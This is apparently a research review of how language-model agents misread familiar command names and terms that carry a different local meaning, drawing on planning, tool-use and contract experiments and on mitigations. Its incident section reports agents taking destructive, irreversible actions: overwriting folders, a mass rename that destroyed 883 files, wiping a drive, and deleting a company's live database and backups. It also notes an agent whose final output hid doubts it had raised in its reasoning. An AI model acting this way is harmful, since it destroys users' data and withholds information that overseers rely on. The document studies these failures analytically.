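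Gemini 3 Pro solved more Blocksworld problems with random names (39) than with standard ones (35), although a difference of four could easily be chance.

Debnath and colleagues wanted to separate the difficulty of a problem from the difficulty of reading it. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, each time replacing a larger share of the action and property names with meaningless ones. The shortest solution to each problem stayed the same length.

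| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The overall decline is fairly convincing because the problems were identical, but 40 problems are too few to establish its shape. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more actions that were malformed or that the rules did not allow at that point. An agent that struggles with unfamiliar names may therefore give no warning, though a planning program would catch these particular mistakes.

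Ordinary word knowledge can also help an agent plan. In *EvoPlan*, Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026) tested planners on problems whose goals and actions used different words, such as a goal of making something "heated" when the available action was "toast". A conventional planner solved 44% of such household tasks and none of the Blocksworld ones, because it could not connect the words. A system that first used a language model to match the two vocabularies solved 98% to 100%. The same matching would probably cause errors in the changed records system, where an agent asked to keep a record safe would match "keep" to "archive".

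### A household command that does less than expected

In *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics*, Borro, Riddle and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini control an agent in a simulated household. At each step, the model received its task, its past actions and a list of available actions. It did not receive the formal rules for what each action did, so it had to rely largely on the actions' names.

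When asked to throw away an apple, the agent usually picked it up, opened the bin and chose DROP. In a real kitchen, the apple would probably land in the bin, but DROP in the simulator only made the agent let go. The task required PUTIN instead. The agent succeeded in one of 50 attempts.

The researchers then tried two changes. They also compared an agent that didn't plan with agents that first wrote a plan, either in the simulator's commands or in English.

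| Version of the task | No plan | Plan in commands | Plan in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| With the hint "you must put the apple in the bin" | 40% | 88% | 100% |
| With DROP removed | 68% | 100% | 100% |

The agent could use PUTIN, since it did so most of the time once DROP was gone. This resembles response competition. But the experiment had no version in which DROP had a neutral name, so it can't show how much of the problem came from the word and how much from hiding the rules.

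DROP is also only partly misleading. It releases the object, as its name suggests, but the object ends up somewhere unexpected. A difference like this may be harder to spot than a complete reversal.

Some failures in the simulator had causes other than misunderstanding an action. The agent succeeded at brushing its teeth in only 10% to 12% of attempts. It often failed because it picked up both the toothbrush and the toothpaste and then had no free hand to open the tube. A hint about this raised its success rate to between 28% and 66%, while starting with an open tube raised it to at least 90%. Borro and colleagues conclude that the agent had trouble solving the problem even when it had the relevant fact.

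### Games with altered rules

Altered games also set familiar expectations against local rules. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, changed the rules of chess, poker, blackjack and a dice game. In their version of poker, for example, five consecutive prime numbers could form a special hand. Eight models read short records of play and tried to work out the rules, but did not play the games.

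Most models identified more than 90% of the normal rules but far fewer of the special ones. On one special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while the corresponding reasoning models scored below 25%. The models' knowledge of the normal games may have interfered, but many special rules were also more complicated. For example, one chess piece could move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test the same rules in an invented game with unfamiliar pieces.

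Jin and colleagues offer a mathematical account of how extra reasoning could make matters worse. If *e* is the error in the model's current guess, each step changes it to

*e*<sub>new</sub> = (1 − *γα*)*e*<sub>old</sub> − *γε*,

where *γ* is how far the model adjusts its guess, *α* is how well its current question addresses the real error, and *ε* is random noise. Suppose *γ* is 0.5 and there is no noise. With a useful question (*α* = 0.8), the error shrinks by 40% at each step. With a misleading one (*α* = −0.2), it grows by 10%. A model that keeps asking which standard poker hand won could therefore move further from the special rule the longer it reasons.

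This description of the problem is plausible, but the comparison of models is weaker evidence that reasoning caused it. Three of the four reasoning models, including a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, appear to have been smaller than the models they were compared with, which might explain part of the gap.

In the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, players can change the rules during play by pushing the word blocks that spell them out on the board. If a player moves one word of WALL IS STOP out of line, for example, walls no longer block the way. Players therefore can't rely on an object's familiar name to know what it currently does.

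van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn (2025), in *Baba is LLM*, asked six models for written solutions to 14 levels. GPT-4o did best, but it sometimes planned to break rules whose words the player could not move. Smaller models often confused objects with the words that named them, or treated WIN as an object. Training two small models further on material about the game improved their descriptions of the levels more than their solutions.

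These results are only weak evidence of interference. Many errors came from misreading the grid of characters, and even GPT-4o often had a reasonable idea but wrote moves that did not carry it out. The researchers did not compare objects that behaved as their names suggest with objects that behaved differently. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better.

### Renamed tools

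An agent's tools usually come with names, descriptions and lists of parameters (the information each tool needs). In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) changed these details without changing what the tools did. In one example, they renamed `currency_conversion.get_rate` to `fx_historical_lookup` but kept its accurate description. The correct tool was always on a list of at most ten.

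The table shows how often four recent models chose the wrong tool or named one that was not on the list. The last column shows the results after the researchers added tools with similar names but different functions.

| Model | Original | Tool renamed | Description reworded | Similar tools added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 19.6% | 9.1% | 13.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9% | 26.7% | 10.1% | 17.8% |
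| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 25.6% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.6% | 31.4% | 14.6% | 20.3% |

Renaming a tool hurt performance more than rewording its description or adding similar tools. The models ran without extended reasoning, so they might make fewer mistakes in normal use.

Some of these errors could come from losing a helpful name. To test whether old preferences also interfered, Qi and colleagues hid the tool list from six open models and asked each one ten times per request which tool it would call. A model that named the same tool eight times had a preference strength of 0.8. The researchers then replaced the preferred tool with an equivalent one that had a different name and a reworded description.

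For Llama-3.1-8B, the error rate was 18% on the fifth of requests with the weakest preferences and 79% on the fifth with the strongest. When the preferred tool was available, the error rate stayed at about 5% to 6% in every group, so the difference was not due to requests with strong preferences being harder. All six models showed this pattern. These results from tool calls, rather than word lists or trivia questions, are good evidence for the prediction that stronger prior learning causes more interference.

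Qi and colleagues also examined five existing methods for reducing tool errors. The methods reduced errors on the original names but strengthened the models' preferences, and error rates after a renaming rose by 2 to 9 percentage points. When the researchers removed the part of one method's adjustment that favoured preferred tools, most of the benefit on the original names remained and the harm elsewhere disappeared. This suggests that the stronger preferences helped cause the errors.

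The experiment still differs from the "archive" case. Renaming a tool removes its old name from the list, so a system can reject any call that uses that name. "Archive" remains on the list, so the system carries out the call. Qi and colleagues' error rates combine calls to old names with calls to existing tools that are wrong for the task.

### Interface drift and what a validator can catch

Software companies often rename parameters, update descriptions and add tools after an agent is in use. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) studies such changes when they leave the tools' functions the same. On 300 requests taken from conversations, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points when descriptions contained outdated examples or marketing language, and by 0.7 points when parameters had new names or a new order. It fell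 by 4.7 points when the researchers added one tool with an overlapping description.

Qi and colleagues found a much larger effect of renamed parameters in the same model. Among calls to the correct tool, the share with faulty parameters rose from 11.6% to 28.4%. The two studies used different requests and scoring rules. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also describe the changes in their conversation test as mild, while Qi and colleagues' new names could be quite unlike the old ones, such as `temporal_ref` for `date`. Neither study alone is enough to conclude that renamed parameters are harmless or dangerous.

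Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested a validator, a program that checks whether a call names a real tool, includes the required parameters and has the right structure. They counted how many new errors it caught on requests that the model had answered correctly before the changes. It flagged 20 of the 22 new errors in the conversation test and all 45 in a second test.

A validator should catch far fewer errors when a command's meaning changes. This is an inference, since the study kept every tool's function the same, but it follows from what the program checks. Suppose an agent always archives account 417 with the call `archive(record_id=417)`:

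| Change to the records system | Result of the old call |
|---|---|
| The parameter `record_id` becomes `account_ref` | Rejected, because a required parameter is missing |
| The tool `archive` becomes `vault_store` | Rejected, because no tool has that name |
| `archive` now deletes the record | Accepted, because the tool, parameter and number are all valid |

In the last case, the call is correctly formed but has the wrong effect. To catch this, the validator would need a separate description of what the agent intended and what the command does, so that it could compare them.

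### How well feedback corrects mistakes

Specific feedback can help a model quickly correct an outdated call. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran the same request again, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 72.7% in the conversation test and from 59.0% to 61.0% in the second test. When the model received the validator's error messages and a summary of the tool, accuracy reached 81.3% and 79.5%. Most of these corrections needed one or two further calls. The method worked less well for Llama-4-Scout, which often failed to name any tool and recovered from only 1 of its 11 new errors.

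Feedback helped much less in Bohnet and colleagues' version of Mystery Blocksworld. Gemini 1.5 Pro had up to ten chances to revise each plan, and in one condition an exact checker judged every attempt. With this checker, the model corrected about 83% of its initial failures on ordinary Blocksworld, raising its score from 49.8% to 91.5%. On Mystery Blocksworld, it corrected only about 19%, and its score rose from 22.3% to 37.3%. Without results for random names, it is unclear whether misleading meanings made the errors harder to correct or whether the model found the renamed problems harder in general.

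The household experiment suggests that the kind of feedback matters too. When Borro and colleagues changed the starting state of the house, for example by leaving the television on and the bin open, plans that the model wrote in advance failed at nearly every task. An agent that chose one action at a time from an updated list succeeded in 58% to 77% of attempts, depending on what it knew about the house when it drafted its plan. The list showed that the bin was already open, because opening it was no longer an option. But a list of possible actions does not show what DROP will do.

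None of these planning, game or tool experiments compares a familiar command that has been given a new effect with a neutral name for the same effect. The closest evidence comes from experiments already described, in which Xu and colleagues changed the meaning of a number in a tool and *Imitation Holds a Key to Evolution* shuffled the effects of actions with opaque names. Neither measured how many unexpected results an agent must see before it stops using a word like "archive" in its ordinary sense.

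## Evidence from contracts, workplaces and deployed agents

Contracts and manuals usually define a term once and use it for many pages. An agent working from a long document may see only the few passages that search software picks out, which may not include the definition. When Wu and Xiao ran this kind of search on commercial contracts, only 29% to 44% of the sets of passages included the relevant definition. By contrast, in most of the experiments described so far, the prompt either stated the new meaning or gave examples of it.

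### Questions with the definition removed

Wu and Xiao used four sets of multiple-choice questions. Language models wrote both the questions and the answer keys from the source material.

| Source | Questions | What the question writer saw |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group | 761 | Examples of each term in use, but no definition |
| Commercial contracts | 1,500 | The definition and one passage that used the term |
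| Glossaries of 35 Reddit communities | 1,391 | The glossary entry and some comments |
| Documentation of a decentralised cryptocurrency exchange | 379 | The glossary entry and some of the documentation |

Models answered each question twice, first without the definition and then with it. In the "Trademarks" example from the distribution agreement, GPT-5.6-terra answered correctly only with the definition. According to the answer key, the distributor need not report a confusingly similar name that is not on the contract's list. A lawyer might disagree, though, and say that using such a name is itself an unauthorized use of a listed trademark.

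"Trademarks" keeps its usual sense in this contract but covers fewer things. "Term" in another contract means only the period from the signing date to a fixed end date. Narrowing a word like this is a milder change than making "archive" mean deletion, but it may be harder to notice because most sentences make sense under either reading.

### Errors on familiar and unfamiliar words

The made-up vocabularies allow the fairest comparison, because Wu and Xiao decided which terms would be redefined common words, invented words or words with their usual meaning before any text was written. The table shows the number of errors behind the rates reported earlier for two models without definitions:

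| Kind of word | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redefined common words | 156 | 69 (44.2%) | 57 (36.5%) |
| Invented words | 158 | 40 (25.3%) | 20 (12.7%) |
| Words with their usual meaning | 142 | 21 (14.8%) | 6 (4.2%) |

Guessing among four options would give a 75% error rate, so context helped both models a lot, even with words they had never seen. GPT-6-astra made half as many errors as DeepSeek on invented words but only about a sixth fewer on redefined ones. A more capable model may be better at inferring an unknown word's meaning from context but still be unlikely to do so for a word it has already learned.

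The gap between redefined and invented words depends partly on which questions are counted. DeepSeek answered another 305 questions about redefined words. With these included, it got 168 of 461 wrong (36.4%), which reduces the gap from 19 percentage points to 11.

Results from real communities are less clear. On Reddit, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 34.3% of questions about glossary terms wrong, compared with 23.5% of questions about words without a glossary entry. GPT-6-astra's two error rates were almost equal, at 14.8% and 14.3%, and it may have learned much of the communities' jargon in training. The comparison between glossary terms and other words is rough, because a word can have a local meaning without appearing in a glossary.

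### Why confidence gives little warning

A missing definition would matter less if the model's answers showed signs of doubt, because an agent could then look up the term or ask. Wu and Xiao measured how well several signs of doubt separate wrong answers from right ones, using a statistic called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one:

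AUROC = (pairs where the wrong answer has more doubt + half the ties) / all pairs.

As an invented example, suppose a model's two wrong answers have doubt scores of 40 and 10, and its three right answers have scores of 30, 20 and 5. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The 40 is higher than all three right answers' scores, and the 10 is higher than only the 5. The wrong answer therefore has the higher score in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. A perfect signal would score 1, and a useless one would score 0.5.

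The table shows how well three signals ranked DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors on the made-up vocabularies. For the third signal, a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B, read the same questions without the answer key.

| Sign of doubt | Redefined common words | Invented words | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among ten further answers | 0.557 | 0.641 | 0.603 |
| Low stated confidence | 0.463 | 0.715 | 0.644 |
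| Uncertainty of the small model | 0.537 | 0.718 | 0.810 |

None of the signals identified errors on redefined words much better than chance. An agent that asked for help with the 20% of questions about these words on which it was least confident would catch only about 20% of its errors.

Stated confidence was more useful for invented words than for redefined ones. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (0.376 to 0.554 for redefined words and 0.637 to 0.785 for invented ones). This is some of the best evidence that an unfamiliar name makes a model doubtful when a misleading one does not, but it comes from one model and a modest number of errors (69 on redefined words and 40 on invented ones).

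Asking again helped only a little. A majority vote among the ten further answers was still wrong for 110 of DeepSeek's 168 errors on redefined words (65%), against 9 of 21 on words with their usual meaning (43%). However, all ten further answers were correct for 61 of its 229 errors across the three kinds of word. This is odd because the first answer was supposed to be the model's most probable one. Some of those errors may therefore not reflect a firm misreading.

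A second model may not be a reliable check either. On the made-up vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, compared with an expected 29% if the two models' errors were unrelated. Some of this overlap probably comes from questions that are hard or faulty for reasons other than local meanings.

Wu and Xiao also tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that outputs confidence scores. On the made-up vocabularies without definitions, these scores separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.643. Adding a short definition that another model wrote from the source raised the AUROC to 0.815 and cut Jev's error rate from 41.8% to 4.6%. The scores were therefore less informative when Jev made more errors. The definitions also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the higher AUROC does not prove that it became better at judging its own answers.

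A small model was much better at predicting errors when it had the answer key. Its risk score for a question was

risk = 1 − P(correct answer),

where P is the probability that the small model gives the correct option without seeing the definition. If it gives that option a 10% chance, the risk is 0.9. On the made-up vocabularies, this score ranked DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.848. It worked for words with their usual meaning too, so it identifies hard questions in general. A company could use it to choose test questions for an agent, but an agent at work has no answer key and could not use it as a warning.

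### What a definition repairs

The source's definition corrected most errors outside the contracts. The table shows the DeepSeek models' accuracy with no definition and with three kinds of definition: the source's wording, a version a model wrote from the source, and the tested model's own explanation, written without the source.

| Questions | None | Original wording | Written from the source | Model's own |
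|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up vocabularies | 69.9% | 96.6% | 94.9% | 70.8% |
| Reddit glossary terms | 65.7% | 93.2% | 79.0% | 61.6% |
| Exchange documentation | 67.2% | 94.0% | 76.0% | 74.0% |

On the made-up vocabularies, providing the original definition corrected 209 wrong answers and made 6 correct ones wrong. Using the model's own explanation corrected 86 and made 79 wrong. On the 180 questions where none of the definitions shared obvious wording with an answer, using the model's own explanation lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 54.4%. This is probably because a model that assumes the usual meaning writes it down and then follows it. Asking an agent to explain "archive" before using the command would therefore probably not reveal that the word means something else in this system.

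The model's own explanations helped somewhat with the exchange documentation. Much of that technology was public in 2025, so the local meanings may have been in the model's training data.

On Reddit, a rewritten definition helped much less than the original entry. But the question writer had seen the original entries and may have echoed their wording, which would make the entries look more helpful than they are. Wu and Xiao recommend that companies keeping definitions in a separate store, called a semantic layer, link each definition to its source.

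Contracts were harder. The definitions raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. They corrected 163 of its 320 errors but introduced 83 new ones. The model answered each question only once per condition, so some changes in both directions may be chance.

A language model sorted the 157 remaining errors by apparent cause. It attributed 53 to a term's usual meaning overriding its definition, 39 to faulty questions, 35 to missing links to other parts of the contract and 15 to inadequate definitions. These labels are only suggestive, because nobody confirmed the causes.

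The share of errors that a definition can fix also depends on the questions. On a separate set of 671 contract questions built around the definitions, the definitions' original wording raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%. The 1,500 questions came equally from five risk bands, as measured by the small model, so hard questions were overrepresented. GPT-5.6-terra's error rate without definitions ranged from 1.0% in the lowest band to 52.3% in the highest. It was 13.2% when weighted to match the full collection of 6,529 questions.

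### How reliable the questions are

Many of the answer keys may be wrong. Two models checked 20 questions from each set against the sources, and both agreed with the key on 18 of the 20 questions from the made-up vocabularies, 13 from the contracts, 5 from the exchange documentation and 3 from Reddit.

One of the researchers reviewed 27 of these 80 questions, most chosen because the two models had disagreed with each other or with the key. The researcher found support for 10 keys, judged 14 questions invalid or impossible to settle from the source, and called 3 borderline. One question offered only the letters A to D as answers, and another depended on an exhibit that was blacked out in the contract. Removing the 14 questions hardly changed the AUROC scores, but most of the other keys remain unchecked. The results from the made-up vocabularies are therefore the most trustworthy, and those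 from Reddit and the exchange are the least.

The study also cannot show how often missing definitions cause trouble in ordinary work. Adding definitions changed the score by at most 0.3 points on an existing test in which models find particular clauses in contracts. It raised accuracy by 1.1 points on another, in which models judge whether a statement follows from a contract. Either definitions seldom matter for such tasks, or these tests include few borderline cases, where it is unclear whether a term applies.

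Multiple-choice questions may also have made the problem look worse than it would be for an agent, because the models could not search the contract, ask a colleague or decline to answer. But an agent has to decide to do one of these things, and the confidence results suggest that it often sees no reason to when a word is familiar.

### An abbreviation that raised doubt

*X-SYNTH* (Raghavan, Nychis and Murty, 2026) includes an example from a real workplace of a model reacting to unfamiliar terms. Models read the computer activity of five sales staff and managers at a large company and had to identify business opportunities that someone should enter in the company's sales platform.

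In one case, a salesperson received an email with the subject "Create FZ for PO" and a contract attached. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the customer from the email thread but flagged "FZ" as unknown. It also could not tell whether "PO" meant a purchase order, a project owner or something specific to the team. It concluded that there was nothing to file.

The researchers' own system had access to 47 of the salesperson's earlier interactions. It used them to infer that "FZ" stood for "Formal Zone", the platform's term for a new opportunity record, and that "PO" meant a purchase order. It recommended filing one.

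Claude's doubt prevented a wrong entry but did not prevent a missed one. Claude expressed the doubt only in its reasoning. Its final output said there were no opportunities to file, so a manager who read only the output would not know that this conclusion depended on two unexplained abbreviations. An unfamiliar name is safer than a misleading one only if the agent reports its doubt or acts on it.

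Suppose instead that the platform called a new opportunity a "case". "Create case for PO" looks like an ordinary request to open a customer-support case, so an agent might create the wrong kind of record without hesitating. The researchers did not test a familiar term with a local meaning, so this contrast is an inference, but it fits the finding that DeepSeek's stated confidence helped somewhat to predict its errors on invented words but not on redefined ones.

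One example can't show how often models notice unfamiliar abbreviations. Raghavan and colleagues work for Workfabric AI, whose system they were testing, and chose the example to illustrate the system's advantage. Claude found 20 of 210 real opportunities on its own and 130 with the system. They attribute much of this difference to company vocabulary, but don't report how many of the missed opportunities involved a term that Claude didn't know.

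### Incidents on real systems

Reports of agents destroying files could provide evidence from outside the laboratory, if a familiar command worked differently on the system the agent was using. The best-known candidate, from July 2025, involves Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs commands on a user's computer. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked it to move the contents of one folder into another.

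According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, Gupta reported that the agent failed to create the new folder, carried on as if it existed, and then overwrote all but one of the files. According to Gupta, the Windows `move` command renames a file when the destination folder does not exist. Each file would have taken the folder's name and replaced the one before it.

There are good reasons to doubt this explanation. According to a copy of the Hacker News discussion on frontpage, Gupta had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool works and used AI to analyse what happened. Microsoft's page on `move`, which Gupta cited, does not describe the behaviour. It also states that the command asks before overwriting a file, except in a batch script (a saved file of commands). According to *MOVE*, an older reference page, the destination must be a directory when someone moves several files.

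People in the discussion disagreed about what the command does when the folder is missing. One wrote that it stops with an error, and another that it creates the folder. PowerShell, a second Windows command-line program, has its own version of the command. According to Microsoft, that version gives the first file the missing folder's name and then reports an error, so it would not overwrite the rest. Some commenters suspected the agent's sandbox, which restricts the files it can reach, because the new folder was outside the project directory. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* describes Gupta's original GitHub post as deleted, which makes the cause harder to establish.

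Even if Gupta was right, the case would be weak evidence of interference. The agent's mistake would have been to believe that a folder existed when it did not. An agent that knew exactly how `move` works could have made the same mistake, and checking for the folder first would have prevented it.

A closer match is *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a report on the user forum of the coding tool Cursor. Bash and zsh are both shells, programs that run the commands a user types. In both, `=~` tests whether text fits a pattern. Bash then stores the matching parts under the name `BASH_REMATCH`. According to Zsh's *mod regex*, zsh normally stores them under other names and uses `BASH_REMATCH` only if the user turns on a particular option.

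The agent used `BASH_REMATCH` in zsh, where it was empty. Suppose the script was meant to take the number from each old filename and put it after "bag_" (an invented example):

| Old name | New name in bash | New name in zsh |
|---|---|---|
| old_0001.jpg | bag_0001.jpg | bag_.jpg |
| old_0002.jpg | bag_0002.jpg | bag_.jpg |
| old_0003.jpg | bag_0003.jpg | bag_.jpg |

In zsh, every file gets the same name and replaces the one before it. The user reported that only one of about 883 images was left. The familiar code runs but gives a different result, as the double equals sign does in Python and Java.

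The report still leaves the cause open. The agent may have correctly identified the shell as zsh but written bash code out of habit, which would be interference. Or it may have mistaken the shell for bash, which would be an error about its environment rather than about what the code meant. The report does not include the script or a session log, and it is unclear which model was responsible because Cursor had chosen it automatically.

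Other serious losses have little to do with changed meanings. In another Cursor user's report, *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, the deletion command worked as it normally does, but misplaced quotation marks made its target the whole drive instead of one folder.

In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of the company PocketOS with one request to its hosting provider, Railway. The backups were on the same storage volume and disappeared too, as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports. The report gives no evidence that the agent assumed the backups would survive, although an agent could easily assume this if it didn't know that a familiar operation, deleting a volume, also deleted the backups on this system. PocketOS's founder put more of the blame on the surrounding systems, including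 Railway's lack of a confirmation step and access permissions that were too broad.

Single incidents like these can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is, because nobody counts the times agents used the same commands safely. Showing that a familiar name caused the failure would also require a comparison in which the same operation has a neutral name. An agent's own explanation isn't enough to establish the cause either. Gemini CLI wrote that its command to create the folder had "likely failed silently", but it was guessing after the files had gone.

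Public reports are also more likely to cover losses that people notice quickly. If an agent ran an "archive" command that deleted records, and nobody needed them until an audit a year later, the company might never connect the loss to the command's name.

Researchers could easily turn the file-renaming case into an experiment. They could give agents the same task in bash and in zsh, tell only some of them which shell they were using, and count how often the scripts relied on `BASH_REMATCH`. If agents who were told they were in zsh still used it, ignorance of the shell could not explain the error, and interference from bash would be a much more likely cause.

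## Which interventions reduce interference

Psychologists have reduced interference in people by changing the kind of material, changing the surroundings, and drawing attention to what is different. Developers can also rename a command, alter how a model picks its next word, fix definitions in the surrounding software, let an agent experiment, or change its training. Researchers have tested few of these remedies on misleading names, so much of the evidence for them comes from related problems.

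### What helps people

In 1963 Delos Wickens, Donald Born and Charles Allen gave people short strings of consonants to remember, one per trial, with a distracting task before each recall. Recall got worse as the strings accumulated. When the researchers switched from consonants to digits, recall rose almost to its starting level. Psychologists call this recovery "release from proactive interference."

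Later experiments often used three words per trial, all from one category such as fruits, and changed the category on the fourth trial for some people only. The release is the share of the lost recall that the change restores:

release = (*R*<sub>changed</sub> − *R*<sub>same</sub>) / (*R*<sub>first</sub> − *R*<sub>same</sub>),

where *R*<sub>first</sub> is recall on the first trial, and the other two are recall on the fourth trial with and without a change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people recall 90% of the words on the first trial. On the fourth they recall 30% if the category stays the same and 75% if it changes. The release is 45/60, or 75%. In a 1970 review, Wickens reported large releases when the meaning of the words changed and little release when only their part of speech did.

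John Gardiner, Fergus Craik and John Birtwistle showed in 1972 that telling people about a change of category can reduce interference even if they are told only at recall. The words in their experiments switched between similar categories, such as from garden flowers to wild flowers, and people tended to miss the change. Those who were told about the new category only at recall still did better than those who were never told. This suggests repeating the definition of "archive" just before an agent uses the command. But no word in these experiments had two meanings, so they resemble a prompt full of outdated values more than a command with a misleading name.

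Learning in a different place can also reduce interference. In 1951 Bilodeau and Schlosberg found that a second list disrupted memory of the first roughly half as much when people learned the two lists in different rooms. The closest result for models comes from Wang and Sun, who used a faked exchange to make one stream of updates look like two separate tasks.

Christopher Wahlheim and Larry Jacoby studied the effect of noticing a change. In their 2013 experiments, people learned two lists in which some cues got a new response, such as *knee–bone* and then *knee–bend*. At the test, they tried to recall the newer response and said whether the pair had changed. They recalled the newer response better than on control pairs when they remembered the change, and worse when they did not.

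An average over all pairs can hide both effects. If people remember a share *r* of the changes, then

average recall = *r* × *h* + (1 − *r*) × *m*,

where *h* is recall when they remember the change and *m* is recall when they don't. With invented values of 0.4 for *r*, 80% for *h* and 40% for *m*, the average is 56%. If recall on control pairs were 55%, there would seem to be no interference, although people did badly on three fifths of the changed pairs. Part of the difference between *h* and *m* may arise because some pairs are easier than others, which makes both the word and the change easier to remember.

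Contrast teaching, which helped students in Oslo learn Java, may work partly by making changes memorable. The equivalent for an agent would be a manual with the wording "archive does not store records here; it deletes them" instead of only "archive deletes records". The longer wording could backfire because it mentions storage, and in Goworek and Dubossarsky's experiment, a sentence containing the usual word often undid a redefinition. Nobody seems to have compared the two wordings.

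### Replacing the name

The most direct remedy is to remove the misleading name. A developer can put a thin layer of software between the agent and the records system, so that when the agent calls a command named "dorvex", the layer runs "archive". Most models did much better with unfamiliar code symbols than with swapped ones, though neutral function names helped less consistently.

Renaming hurts performance when the old name was useful. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a privacy study, *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*. They replaced names and other identifying details in eleven benchmarks with labels such as "LOC-1" and tested five models. The table gives scores for four of the benchmarks and three of the models, first with the original text and then with labels.

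| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from retrieved documents (RGB) | 0.80, 0.32 | 0.69, 0.34 | 0.82, 0.38 |
| Academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.63, 0.55 | 0.47, 0.42 | 0.71, 0.61 |
| Multi-step reasoning (MUSR) | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.63, 0.62 | 0.75, 0.73 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.61, 0.60 | 0.70, 0.78 | 0.69, 0.74 |

Across all eleven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-72B lost 6.9 percentage points on average and the weakest model, Teuken-7B, lost 2.3. On TruthfulQA, however, four of the five models improved. Deußer and colleagues suggest that real names trigger false associations from training. If so, the labels reduced interference, but they did not test this explanation.

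These losses probably overstate how much renaming would hurt an agent's performance, because the labels had no definitions. One question about solar eclipses replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with labels, and nothing in the prompt showed which was which. A renamed command would come with an explanation. When Corrêa and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro planning problems with random names and the full rules for them, it solved only 6% fewer than with the original names.

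Each new name needs to be distinct. On MUSR, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 when every person or place had its own label, 0.58 when a general category replaced each name, and 0.52 when the same blank marker replaced every name. Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no clear difference.

Names may matter less than descriptions. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) presents Pinductor, a system in which a language model writes a program that predicts what each action does and a planner then uses the program. Pinductor earned less reward in its simulated worlds when vague labels replaced the meaningful names of environments and objects. A rival system that also learned from the hidden state of each world lost less reward, and in some worlds it improved. The paper mentions that vague labels may have removed misleading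 expectations, but with ten runs per condition, some of these differences could be due to chance.

In another test, set in a block-stacking world, the model had one try per run at writing the program. The program was exactly right in 36% of 50 runs with the normal prompt and in 55% of 20 runs when the classes in the code had generic names, a difference that could be chance. When a neutral sentence replaced the task description, the program was exactly right in one run in ten.

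Renaming makes most sense for the few commands whose local meaning differs from the usual one. An accurate name such as "delete_permanently" should work better than a neutral one because the agent's existing knowledge would help, though this is an inference. Neither kind of name changes the emails and logs in which people still write "archive".

### Steering the model towards its prompt

Context-aware decoding, which Weijia Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps the name and changes how the model picks its next word. The software runs the model twice, once with the relevant text in the prompt and once without it. It then gives each candidate word *y* a new score:

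new score(*y*) = (1 + α) *z*<sub>with</sub>(*y*) − α *z*<sub>without</sub>(*y*).

Here *z* is the model's ordinary score for the word, and α sets the strength of the correction. Subtracting the second score removes some of what the model would have said anyway. Suppose, with invented scores and α set to 1, that a model is completing the sentence "The archive command will … the record":

| Next word | Score with the manual | Score without it | New score |
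|---|---|---|---|
| store | 3 | 4 | 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 |
| delete | 2 | 0 | 2 × 2 − 0 = 4 |

If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "delete" rises from 27% to 88%.

The same correction can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose "archive" has its usual meaning and the manual mentions deletion only in passing, so that with the manual "store" scores 4 and "delete" scores 2.5. The model then gives "store" a probability of 82%. If the scores without the manual are the same as before, the correction changes the scores to 4 for "store" and 5 for "delete", and the probability of "store" falls to 27%.

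Shi and colleagues found the method especially useful when the prompt contradicted what a model had learned, but it lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on Wu and Xiao's contract questions. One possible reason is that contracts often narrow a word's meaning rather than replace it, so the correction also subtracts knowledge the model needs. The method roughly doubles the computation for each word and requires access to the model's scores, which many commercial services do not fully provide. These tests did not involve agents taking actions.

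Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, tried a cheaper form of steering on agents. They add a small vector δ to the model's final internal state *h* before the model converts it into word scores:

scores = (*h* + δ) *W*<sup>T</sup>,

where *W* is the matrix that does the conversion. The vector starts at zero. Before each action, one training step adjusts it so that the model predicts the text in its own prompt slightly better. If a website labels its search button "Go", for example, the model becomes more likely to write "Go" than "Search".

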